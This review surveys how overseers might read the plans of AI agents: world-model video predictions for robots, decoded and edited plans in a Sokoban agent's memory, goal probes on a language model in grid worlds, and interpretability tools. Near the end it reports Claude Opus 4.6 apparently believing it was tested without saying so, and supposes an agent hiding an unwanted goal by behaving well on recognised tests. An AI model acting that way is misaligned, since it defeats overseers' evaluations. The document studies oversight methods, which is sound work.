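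Once the robot has moved, the overseer can also compare the predicted images with the real ones. Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, found that how closely they matched helped to distinguish successful attempts from failed ones. When one successful and one failed attempt were picked at random, the successful one had the closer match 77 per cent of the time for one model and 88 per cent for another. These figures leave out tasks where failed attempts matched better on average, so they overstate how well the method would work on a new task. In many of the excluded cases the robot had stalled, and a still scene is easy to predict.

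### Predicting success when an action should fail

To catch a failure such as a slipping stapler in advance, an overseer could give the robot's commands to a second world model, which would generate a video of their consequences. The overseer could then compare this video with the one the robot generated alongside the commands. Qiao and colleagues used this comparison, together with a picture of the finished task, as a training signal, and raised a real robot arm's average success rate on four tasks from 43.4 to 75.1 per cent.

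This works as a safety check only if the second model predicts failures as readily as successes. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 versions of robot world models for what they call optimism bias, the tendency to show success after an action that should fail. They took commands or instructions for a successful action and introduced one of six faults, such as too weak a grip or letting go too early. A vision-language model then judged whether the generated video still showed success. Nine of the 12 versions showed success in more than half of these cases.

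Yang and colleagues trace the bias to training data, which consist mostly of successful demonstrations. After further training on such data, the smaller DreamDojo model showed the task completed in 92 per cent of its videos when the commands were correct, up from 14 per cent. But when the commands should have failed, the share of its videos that showed failure fell from 48.7 to 23.1 per cent. Part of that fall may be because the earlier version seldom showed a completed task under any commands.

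An overseer would learn very little from a success video made by the retrained model. Suppose a plan is equally likely to work or fail, and the same rates apply, so that the model shows success for 92 per cent of the plans that work and about 77 per cent of those that fail. A video of success then raises the chance that the plan will work only from 50 to 54 per cent. A video of failure is more useful, because it raises the chance of failure from 50 to 74 per cent.

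World models also have trouble with actions that a skilled operator would not take. Chen and colleagues gave six models, all trained on expert demonstrations, a wider range of commands, including slightly altered expert actions and random but feasible ones. They compared each video with a simulator's record of the same commands. All six models did worse on these commands than on expert actions. Some videos were visibly broken, but others showed smooth, believable movement that did not match the commands. Training on a wider range of actions reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

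Some faults in a world model can be detected without a record of the correct outcome. In *World Models as Group Actions*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a model that generates video for a moving robot. When they commanded no movement, the view still drifted. A movement followed by its reverse did not return to the starting point, and the same commands produced different movements on repeated runs. The videos looked plausible throughout. An overseer could run these tests on a world model before relying on it.

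Unfamiliar objects can cause a more dangerous error. *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied a robot arm in a toy kitchen. One program proposed several plans, a world model predicted a video of each outcome, and a vision-language model chose among the videos. A cooker that stood in the arm's way was not in the world model's training data, and in the predicted video it became distorted and then disappeared. The route looked clear, so the vision-language model chose a plan that would hit the cooker.

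The checker assessed the predicted videos correctly, so a better checker would not have helped. The researchers instead looked for objects that became distorted in the prediction, removed them from the starting image, and ran the world model again. They then pasted the objects back into the predicted video at their original positions. If the arm passed through one of them, the checker could reject the plan. This raised the success rate by up to three times when unfamiliar objects were present. The method assumes the objects stay still, so it can show that the arm will hit the cooker but not where the cooker will fall.

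Imagined futures sometimes contain information about whether an action will fail. *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026) fitted a linear probe to the futures that a world action model imagined for slightly different actions in a simulated kitchen. On average, the probe's ranking of the actions had a correlation of 0.19 with the real outcomes, compared with 0.01 for the model's own estimate of their value. A probe of the real future reached 0.15, so using the imagined future instead made the ranking no worse. A correlation of 0.19 can help a robot choose among many candidates, but it is too weak for an overseer to judge whether a particular action is safe.

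### Leaving the video out

Generating video takes time, and a robot may not need it to act. In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to predict both video and commands, but skipped generating the video when the robot acted. They compared it with two designs that do generate video and with a version that had no video training. The table gives success rates on two sets of simulated tasks.

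| Design | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Video in training only | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Video and commands generated together | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Video first, then commands | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video at all | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Learning to predict video clearly helped, but generating it before acting made little difference. In a towel-folding task with a real robot, the version without video training succeeded only 10 per cent of the time. Skipping video generation cut the time needed to choose a set of commands from 810 milliseconds to 190.

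*Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) lists several recent systems that skip or reduce video generation at run time because of the computation it requires. Engineers therefore have a practical reason to remove the video that an overseer would watch.

The video seems to matter more in unfamiliar surroundings. Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *iWAM*, trained the Fast-WAM design and a video-first design on varied robot recordings, then tested them on tasks and scenes outside the training data. In simulation, Fast-WAM succeeded in 9.2 per cent of trials and the video-first design in 96.7 per cent. On real robots, the figures were 13.3 and 80.0 per cent. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that generating a video of the future lets the robot use what the video model learned from its much larger collection of videos.

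This is encouraging for oversight, since an overseer most wants to see the plan in unfamiliar situations. But Kapoor and colleagues also show that the robot can get much of the same benefit without finishing the video. Their system, iWAM, runs the video model once on random noise and uses its internal activity to choose the commands, with about a sixth of the delay. Each sample of noise corresponds to a particular future, so an overseer could in principle generate the full video on another computer, though it would be a reconstruction of a future that the robot never rendered.

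A faster version of DreamZero raises a similar problem. Ye and colleagues trained it to produce finished commands while the video is still mostly noise, which cut the delay from about 350 to 150 milliseconds. An overseer could let the model finish the video afterwards, but the model would have chosen the robot's commands without the details added then.

### A picture beside the action

The video a robot generates may not drive its actions, just as rats in the eight-arm maze kept replaying an old goal after they had stopped going there. Engineers train the model to generate the video, so the video may look realistic even if the robot's commands don't depend on it.

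How much a robot depends on the video it generates can change during a single task. *Learning to Use Imagination* (2026) reports that imagined futures are more useful while a robot is reaching for an object, and that during contact the robot depends more on current images, its sense of its own position and precise local control. The video may therefore be least informative about the robot's commands during contact, when it could crush or drop something.

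The commands may also depend on only part of the video. Tang, Wang and colleagues (*What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, 2026) found that adding noise to the imagined future changed the commands by less than 1 per cent, while swapping its earlier and later parts changed them by 13 to 14 per cent in unfamiliar conditions. A delivery robot of this kind might generate a sharp picture of tulips beside the path, but send the same commands to its wheels if the tulips were blurred.

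## A Sokoban agent with no built-in model: locating the plan in its memory

DRC, one of the agents in the Sokoban comparison, has no rollouts for an overseer to read, only a policy network that turns the board into a move. When Chung and colleagues gave a predictor the contents of DRC's memory, the predictor's forecasts of the next five moves improved only moderately. Other researchers have found a plan in that memory and rewritten it to see whether the agent follows the new version.

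### A memory laid out like the board

DRC is short for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. A ConvLSTM is a network layer that keeps a grid of memory from one step to the next. In the agent that Bush and colleagues examined, the grid has one position for each of the board's 64 squares, and each of the three layers stores 32 numbers at every position. To update a position, a layer combines the numbers there with those at the eight positions around it. The network runs through its three layers three times before every move, and each run is called a tick. Information can therefore spread nine squares before the agent moves, and a separate connection passes a summary of the whole board to every position.

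Bush and colleagues trained the agent on 250 million moves. It earned 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level, and it lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. They also trained the network to estimate its future reward, but not to predict where the boxes would go. After training, the agent solved 97.3 per cent of new levels from the standard set.

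*An investigation of model-free planning* judged DRC's planning from its behaviour, by testing whether the agent copes with unfamiliar levels, learns from little data and benefits from extra time to think. To provide that time, experimenters hold the agent still at the start of a level while the network keeps running. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that six of these thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7 per cent.

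Bush and colleagues built levels that need different amounts of foresight. A box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearest target permanently blocks the corridor. The agent solved at least half of the levels with a two-square corridor without extra time to think. It needed two thinking steps to do as well when the corridor was 10 squares long, and three when it was 14. One would expect this if some computation in the network had to progress along the corridor.

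Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that DRC also sometimes delays on its own, by walking in circles before a push it can't undo. The plan they decoded changed 60 per cent faster during these detours than at other times. But an agent that had learned many rules of thumb might behave the same way, so the evidence for a plan has to come from inside the network.

### Two labels for every square

Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would store a plan as two labels on each square. One label is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the other is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. A label is "never" if its event won't happen again in that level.

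Suppose the agent, a box and a target are in a row from left to right, with one empty square between the box and the target. The agent solves the level by moving right twice.

| Square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is there at the start | Agent | Box | Nothing | Target |
| Agent will step onto it from | Never | Left | Left | Never |
| Agent will push a box off it to | Never | Right | Right | Never |

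After the first move, both labels for square 2 change to "never". The labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill them in only after each episode ended.

They then fitted linear probes to predict the labels from the network's memory. The smallest probes took as input the 32 numbers at a single position in one layer, and larger ones also used the eight positions around it. Baseline probes used the raw board instead. Since "never" is the right answer for most squares, they computed an F1 score for each of the five answers and averaged them, which gives the rarer directions equal weight. The table shows these averages for the second layer, on new levels.

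| Label | Memory, one square | Memory, 3 × 3 squares | Board, one square | Board, 3 × 3 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's step | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Box push | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

Reading the neighbouring positions adds little, so the network seems to store each label at the square it concerns. The baseline is fairly easy to beat, because a linear probe given nine squares can't compute a route. A small network given the whole board would have been a stricter test of how much planning DRC had already done.

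These labels are much easier to decode than the timing of moves. The probes for each of DRC's next ten moves were barely more accurate than probes that read the raw board, although they had 64 times as many weights as the single-square probes.

### Routes that grow from both ends

Bush and colleagues drew the decoded labels as arrows on the board after each tick and watched routes form. One chain of arrows grows forwards from a box and another grows backwards from a target until they meet. The network extends several chains in the same tick.

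This resembles bidirectional search, in which two short searches together examine fewer squares than one long one. On a large open floor, 221 squares lie within ten steps of a box, counting its own, but only 61 lie within five, so two searches that meet halfway examine at most 122. DRC updates every square at once, so it saves time instead, because the two chains meet in about half the ticks that a single chain would need.

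The first routes are often wrong. In one level, the decoded route pushed a box into a corridor where it would have cut the agent off from another box and target. Within a few ticks, a longer route had replaced it. In other levels, the plan sent two boxes to the same target and then redirected one. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, new arrows led around it. When they removed a wall, opening a shorter route, the plan changed in some levels but not in others.

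These examples come from levels that the researchers designed to make plans easy to see, but there is broader evidence from ordinary levels. Over 1,000 episodes, the decoded labels became better predictions of what the agent later did while it stood still for five steps, or 15 ticks. An overseer who decodes the memory too early may therefore see a route that the network is about to drop. MuZero's visit counts would show that its search had favoured another branch, but a single decoding of DRC's memory doesn't show that the route is about to change.

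Bush and colleagues found similar labels in a network that has no memory and passes each board through 24 blocks in turn. Probes for box pushes improved until about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's steps until about the sixteenth. This suggests that the network first works out where the boxes should go and then how the agent can get behind them.

### Writing a different route into memory

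A probe has a vector of weights w for each label. To write label k onto a square, Bush and colleagues added that label's vector to the numbers g at the corresponding position:

g′ = g + wₖ

The researchers tested this on 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and on another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without interference, the agent takes the short option. At every step, they wrote "never" on the squares of the short option. They also wrote the appropriate direction on the first square of the long option, stopping once the agent had made that move. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level the long way. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random vectors of similar size.

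| Layer | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan changed along with the behaviour. Its arrows followed the long path, including squares the researchers had not altered, so the network seems to have completed the route from the part they wrote.

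An intervention can work for the wrong reason. In most of these tests, random vectors made the agent take the long route about 30 per cent of the time, perhaps because they disrupted its memory of the short one. When the researchers intervened only on the long route, the random vectors succeeded less often, especially in tests on the agent's own path.

A third set of levels used the blocked-corridor problem, and the agent failed all 200 without thinking time. Writing a single arrow, either for the agent to enter the corridor or for it to push the box out of the way, could let the agent solve levels without that time. In the second layer, the arrow for the agent worked well, but the arrow for the box did no better than a random vector. Single-square probes read box pushes most accurately in that layer, so probe accuracy may not show which layer is best for changing a plan.

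### Accurate probes that steer nothing

An accurate probe may read something the network never uses, which is why a successful intervention is stronger evidence. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues compared the two kinds of evidence on difficult levels, using their own copy of DRC. They made the smallest change that would raise a probe's score to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

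Here h is the network's activity and p is the probe's vector of weights. Suppose h = (2, 1), p = (3, 4) and α = 30. The current score h·p is 10 and ‖p‖² is 25, so the researchers add (30 − 10)/25 of p to h. The result is (4.4, 4.2), which has a score of 30.

The effect in the table is the percentage of interventions after which the agent acted as the new label implied. The best case counts an intervention as successful if any alternative worked, because the agent often resists a push that would leave a box stuck.

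| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Average effect | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box is fairly accurate, but editing what it reads rarely changes what the agent does. An overseer could use the probe as a warning, but not to stop the agent from pushing a particular box.

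Even when an edit worked, its effect tended not to last. Once the researchers stopped editing the memory to favour a poor plan, DRC usually formed a better one and followed it. They had changed only one square at a time, so the rest of the memory may still have contained the old route.

### The channels that carry the path

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) shows how to read the plan without probes. Each of the 32 numbers at a position belongs to a channel, a grid with one number for each square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels across the three layers. In 20 of them, a strong value on a square means that the agent will push a box from that square in the channel's direction. Ten more represent the agent's own steps in the same way, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 the path channels. Most of the remaining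 37 mark targets, represent the next move or have no clear meaning.

To find out whether the agent needs this memory, they wiped chosen channels at each step, leaving only what the network could recompute from the current board. Wiping the path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while wiping the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. Wiping the same number of path channels, chosen at random, cut it by 41.3 per cent. Bush and colleagues' interventions showed that a route written into memory can direct the agent, and the wiping shows that the agent relies on such routes to solve difficult levels.

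Editing the box channels changed the agent's move as intended in 86.3 per cent of attempts, slightly more than the 82.5 per cent for the earlier box probe. For the agent's own steps, editing the channels worked in 53.2 per cent of attempts, compared with 20.7 per cent for the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

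The highest intervention score, 99.7 per cent, came from four channels that represent only the next move. A high score therefore doesn't prove that researchers have found a plan, because changing the last stage before an action will almost always change the action, whether or not that stage contains a plan.

Because they knew what the channels meant, the researchers could also interpret the weights that connect them. These weights form kernels, small grids of numbers that the network applies at every square. The network uses them to build a route as follows:

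1. Some kernels respond to boxes, targets and the agent by placing strong values on or near them.
2. Extension kernels copy a strong value from one square to the next. Some work forwards along the channel's direction and others work backwards.
3. Weaker kernels copy values between channels with different directions, so a route tends to turn only when it can't go straight on.
4. Walls and targets contribute negative values, which stop the route from spreading into them.
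5. Channels for different directions suppress one another at the same square, so a small lead grows until one direction remains.

Dead ends disappear because the extension kernels also spread negative values. In one large level, a chain growing backwards from the target went straight on at a junction, then turned and ran into a wall. The negative value at the wall spread back to the junction and weakened the chain along the way. A new chain then grew from the junction in another direction and met the one from the box.

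When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network's route went through it. They repeated this test on suitable moments from 512 levels. Removing the negative value preserved the neighbouring part of the route in 85.1 per cent of cases in channels for distant moves, and in 48.9 per cent in channels for imminent moves. Negative values in the channels for imminent moves also have other uses, such as suppressing rival directions.

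The researchers found similar channels and kernels in four other trained copies of DRC. They still don't know what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan.

### A route without its reason

Even a correct map of the agent's route may not tell an overseer why the agent prefers it. Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether DRC, which loses points for every step, compares the lengths of routes. They loaded two unfinished routes into its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The agent took the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one still two, the agent took the shorter one.

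The network seems to favour a route that connects early and strongly. Routes grow at a limited speed, so this route is usually also the shortest, and in ordinary play the network would rarely behave differently from one that favoured the shortest route.

Researchers disagree about whether this process is a search. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) looked for predicted plan values in the network and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that DRC does not generate several plans, predict the value of each and select the best. Bush and colleagues see evidence of evaluation in how the network replaces unworkable routes with better ones. The later work on kernels suggests a position between the two. Rival routes do compete, but the network compares the strength of their signals rather than an explicit forecast of reward.

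### Decoding a forager's future position

Sokoban suits this kind of analysis because the whole board is visible and DRC's memory is laid out like the board. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) uses methods borrowed from neuroscience to study agents in a more open world. The agents live in an arena of 96 × 96 squares but see only 9 × 11 at a time. They have to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. Their memory consists of 512 numbers with no map-like layout, and they have no built-in world model. After exploring a new arena, they return to food patches by direct routes.

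The researchers recorded the agent's memory and position throughout each episode. They then fitted linear decoders to predict from the memory how far and in which direction the agent would move over a given number of steps. For up to 50 to 100 steps ahead, the decoders were more accurate than a baseline built from the agent's average movement. They could also recover positions equally far in the past.

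Simmons-Edler and colleagues take this as a sign of long-range planning, but the evidence is weaker than for DRC. An agent's current position can help predict where it will be later, especially because these agents regularly return to their starting point. A decoder given only the current position would have been a better baseline.

The result also depended on an extra training task in which the network reported its position relative to the start. Without that task, decoding accuracy fell to chance and the agents did worse in large arenas. This suggests that tracking their position helps the agents, but the researchers did not edit the memory to test whether this would change where an agent went.

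### A map instead of a sequence

Pfeiffer and Foster searched their recordings for bursts in which the decoded position moved smoothly across the arena. Searching DRC for the same pattern would miss its plan, because the squares of a route are active together and don't appear in the order the agent will visit them. The final push can be among the first to appear, because one chain starts at the target. With four boxes and four targets, the most probable position would jump around the board while the plan steadily improved.

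DRC's map contains some information about time. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, short-term channels represent the first push and long-term channels the second. Once the first box has passed, the second direction moves into the short-term channels. Otherwise, the order mostly has to be worked out from the layout, since a box can't leave the third square of a route before it has left the second.

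Bush and colleagues had to guess this format before they could fit a probe, whereas neuroscientists already knew how to read a position from place cells. But in the ripple experiments, neuroscientists could only cut short the path a rat was replaying and could not replace it with another. In DRC, researchers replaced a short route with a long one, and the agent took the long one.

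## A language model in a grid world: decoding its map, goal and next moves

DRC was rewarded for pushing boxes onto targets, so researchers who decoded its route already knew what the route was for. Most agents in use today run on language models, which people direct in words and which have learned associations from their training text. An overseer who decodes such an agent's next moves may still not know its goal.

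Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked inside GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose internal numbers anyone can inspect, for its goal and next moves. They drew grids in text, with one symbol per square, and instructed the model to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. At each step, the model received the current grid, wrote out its reasoning and named a direction. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from empty rooms to mazes.

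Every move the model made in empty rooms was on a shortest route to the goal, compared with 66.6 per cent of its moves in the mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model doesn't seem to have relied on quirks of the layout.

### A blurred map

A language model splits text into tokens, here one for each square, and each of its layers computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token. Arghal and colleagues recorded the activations at the last three tokens before the model began to reason, and again just before it named its move. They fitted a probe to predict from these activations and a square's coordinates whether the square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. Applying the probe to every square produced a map.

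On 11 × 11 grids, a small non-linear probe labelled 75.7 per cent of squares correctly, while a linear probe labelled 39.1 per cent correctly. The researchers infer that the model stores the map in a non-linear form. But the linear probe would have failed even if the activations had contained the goal's coordinates in the simplest possible form. It adds a score for the activations to a score for the coordinates, so it can't check whether the two match.

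The decoded maps showed roughly where the agent and the goal were, but few details of the walls. Depending on the grid size, the probe labelled the goal's square correctly in 83 to 99 per cent of cases, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. When the researchers kept only the most probable square, that square was less than two steps from the goal on average, even on the largest grids.

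### Mistakes that fit the map

The true grid was in the prompt, so the decoded map is most useful to an overseer where it differs from that grid. Suppose the goal is to the agent's right, but the agent moves up. If its internal map places the goal above it, the agent is pursuing the correct goal with the wrong map, which is a model error. If the map is correct, the agent may be pursuing something else.

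Arghal and colleagues computed the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the moves the agent made. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map. The share was 88.4 per cent in grids with few walls and 37.4 per cent in mazes. They conclude that many apparent failures come from an inaccurate map rather than from the agent not pursuing the goal.

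The percentage makes the evidence for this look stronger than it is. If the agent were acting on the decoded map, its moves should fit that map better than they fit the true grid, but 82.5 per cent of moves were right on the decoded map and about 87 per cent on the true grid. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, between 61 and 87 per cent, depending on grid size, were right on the true grid, so many of the differences between the two maps must be decoding errors.

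Some of the matches will also be coincidental, because in an open room two of the four directions often lead closer to the goal. Comparing the moves with maps decoded from unrelated grids would show how many mistakes a wrong map can account for by chance. The researchers instead allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal. The decoded maps then accounted for more moves than the true grid did, but allowing more positions makes any move more likely to fit.

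They also used activation patching to test whether the decoded information affects the agent's choice. They ran the model on two grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal and called for different moves, then copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers did change it, but that replaces nearly everything the model has computed at the patched tokens. Unlike the edits to DRC's memory, these results don't show that the agent's moves depend on the information the probes decode.

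### Upcoming moves, before and after reasoning

To look for a plan, the researchers trained a small transformer to predict the agent's next ten moves from the same activations. The transformer predicted all ten at once, so it couldn't guess later moves by continuing from earlier ones.

The best version predicted the next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time from activations recorded before the reasoning, and 66.5 per cent of the time from those recorded after it. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. From the fifth move onwards, however, the activations from before the reasoning gave better predictions. Predictions from them were right for all of the first five moves in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing.

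The accuracy of decoding the map also fell after reasoning, from 75 to 60 per cent. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the wider surroundings to the immediate move. But the map may still be available elsewhere. A language model can attend to any earlier token, including the grid and its own written reasoning, so the last three tokens don't need to contain a copy.

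The improvement on the next move is of limited use to an overseer, because once the model has finished reasoning, it usually gives its chosen move a probability close to 1. The overseer could let the model write the move, then read it before allowing the action. A decoder would be more useful for later moves, but this one predicted them poorly. GPT-OSS-20B chooses afresh before every step, so it may not have had a five-move plan to decode. The researchers also compared the decoder only with guessing, not with a decoder given the grid alone.

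### A key that opens nothing

Arghal and colleagues then added a key to some grids. In the instructions, they told the model that the key can unlock doors, but still asked it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible.

| Grid | Use of the key | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked door on the way to the goal | Opens the door | 100% | 100% |
| No door | None | 98.9% | 17.0% |
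| Two equally short paths, key on one | None | 71.4% | 67.3% |

In the grid without a door, 75 per cent of the agent's wrong moves took it towards the key, including on runs where it never picked the key up. In the grid with two paths, it reached the goal slightly less often than in an identical grid without a key, where it succeeded 75.5 per cent of the time. It took the path with the key about two times in three, but the researchers don't report how often it took that path without the key there, so it may have preferred the path partly for other reasons.

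They suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competes with the instructions. The map probe could not have revealed this because it learned to find the square marked as the goal in the prompt, whatever the agent was pursuing. It would still correctly label that square "goal" in the decoded map while the agent was on its way to the key.

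### One path, several goals

Even a perfectly decoded path can fit several goals. Suppose an agent starts at A in the grid below, and a decoder shows that it will move up, up and right, which takes it to the key.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | | Key | Start C | Goal | Start B |
| Row 2 | | | | | |
| Row 3 | Start A | | | | |
| Row 4 | Door | | | | |

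The agent might be heading for the key, or it might be crossing the key's square on a shortest route to the goal. It might be getting as far from the door as it can. Or it might have no destination and just have a habit of going up to the wall and then right. An overseer can tell these explanations apart by also starting the agent from B and C.

| Explanation | From A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|
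| Heading for the goal | Up, up, right | Left | Right |
| Fetching the key | Up, up, right | Left | Left |
| Getting away from the door | Up, up, right | No move | Right |
| Following the habit | Up, up, right | Right, into the wall | Right |

If the decoded move is left from B and right from C, only the goal is consistent with both moves. However, the agent might have learned to go to the fourth square of the top row, where the goal has always been. To check, the overseer could move the goal to the bottom of column 3 and start the agent from C again. The agent should now go down if it follows the goal, but still go right if it prefers the old square. Pfeiffer and Foster's daily change of HOME served a similar purpose.

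Decoding errors weaken each test. Suppose the decoder is right about the next move 66.5 per cent of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other three directions, at about 11 per cent each. When the agent is at C, the decoder is about six times as likely to output "right" if the agent is heading for the goal as if it is fetching the key. If the decoder outputs "right", an overseer who initially considered both equally likely should be 86 per cent sure that the agent is heading for the goal, and 97 per cent sure if a second, independent test of this kind also favours the goal. With a decoder that is right 41.5 per cent of the time, the first test would leave the overseer only 68 per cent sure.

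The overseer could run the same tests by watching the agent move. Inferring rewards from behaviour is an established field called inverse reinforcement learning. Arghal and colleagues note that an experimenter who designs the environments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions, including that the agent sees everything, acts optimally and carries its goal over perfectly to new situations. Language-model agents are unlikely to meet these assumptions. Decoding gives an answer before the agent acts, and a reliable internal map would help distinguish a wrong belief from a different goal.

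Neither method can pick out a goal that isn't on the overseer's list. The list above, for example, has no entry for an agent that usually heads for the goal but sometimes goes after a nearby key, as GPT-OSS-20B seems to do. An agent with an unwanted goal might also behave well whenever that serves its purpose. If it recognised the grids as a test, it could plan the expected route from every starting position.

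### A rhyme chosen before the line

A language model can also have a goal without a decodable path to it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) examined how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

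The researchers trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. At the line break, before the model had started the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. The "rabbit" features also helped select the word "like" several words before the rhyme, so the model seems to have chosen earlier words to lead to its ending.

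They then changed the features in the model. Suppressing "rabbit" made the model write a different sentence that ended in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. In the carrot couplet, steering the features had an effect only when applied at the line break.

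Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The model may not always plan, or the imitation may lack the right features. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations at the end of lines that rhyme with one sound, subtracted the average for another sound, and added the difference at the end of a new first line. This changed the second line's rhyme and the words before it. For example, one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering, and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards words like "light".

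Maar and colleagues tested whether the earlier words lead towards the rhyme by removing the first line and the final word, then asking each model to complete what was left. For every model, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than expected by chance.

These experiments are good evidence that the model plans an endpoint for the line and that this endpoint affects what it writes. They don't show that the model simulated the words leading up to it. A rollout would contain those words in order, whereas the features at the line break represented candidates for the last word. An overseer who read these features would know how the line was likely to end, but not the words before the ending.

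### Reading internal states as text

Finding "rabbit" among 30 million features takes a lot of work. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool that writes out what an activation represents. It uses two copies of the language model, one to turn a vector of activations into text and the other to turn that text back into a vector. Training rewards the pair for recovering the original vector, and their reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

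The translators for Dreamer agents could describe only what their training descriptions mentioned. This tool also learns from written summaries at first, but afterwards it can describe anything that helps to rebuild the vector. However, the reconstruction target does not require the text to be true.

The researchers applied the tool to the carrot couplet in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and it produced text at the line break that mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in that text, then converted the original and edited versions back into vectors. When they added the difference between the vectors to the model's activations, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

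The text also contains invented details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, for example, it may name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that such claims usually fit the general theme, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring tokens. Text that gets the theme right helps someone form a hypothesis, but an overseer often needs the detail. If a readout is right that the agent is looking for an object but wrong about which one, the overseer could be unable to tell whether the agent is after the goal or the key.

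Other tools identify individual concepts instead of producing sentences. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present preliminary work in *Circuits Updates* on an improved version of one such tool, the Jacobian lens, that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

Anthropic used the text tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the tool helped reveal cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Nobody can directly check what a model believes, but such suspicions appeared in the tool's output more often on tests than on real use. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes better monitoring of internal activity as urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for an overseer to read. The UK government's AI Security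 Institute is cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

### Who chose the goal

Pfeiffer and Foster chose which well to fill with chocolate milk, so they could compare their rats' decoded paths with a known destination. Arghal and colleagues also chose the goal, by writing the instructions, but GPT-OSS-20B still sometimes went for the key. An overseer who knows an agent's instructions therefore still has to find out what else it learned to pursue.
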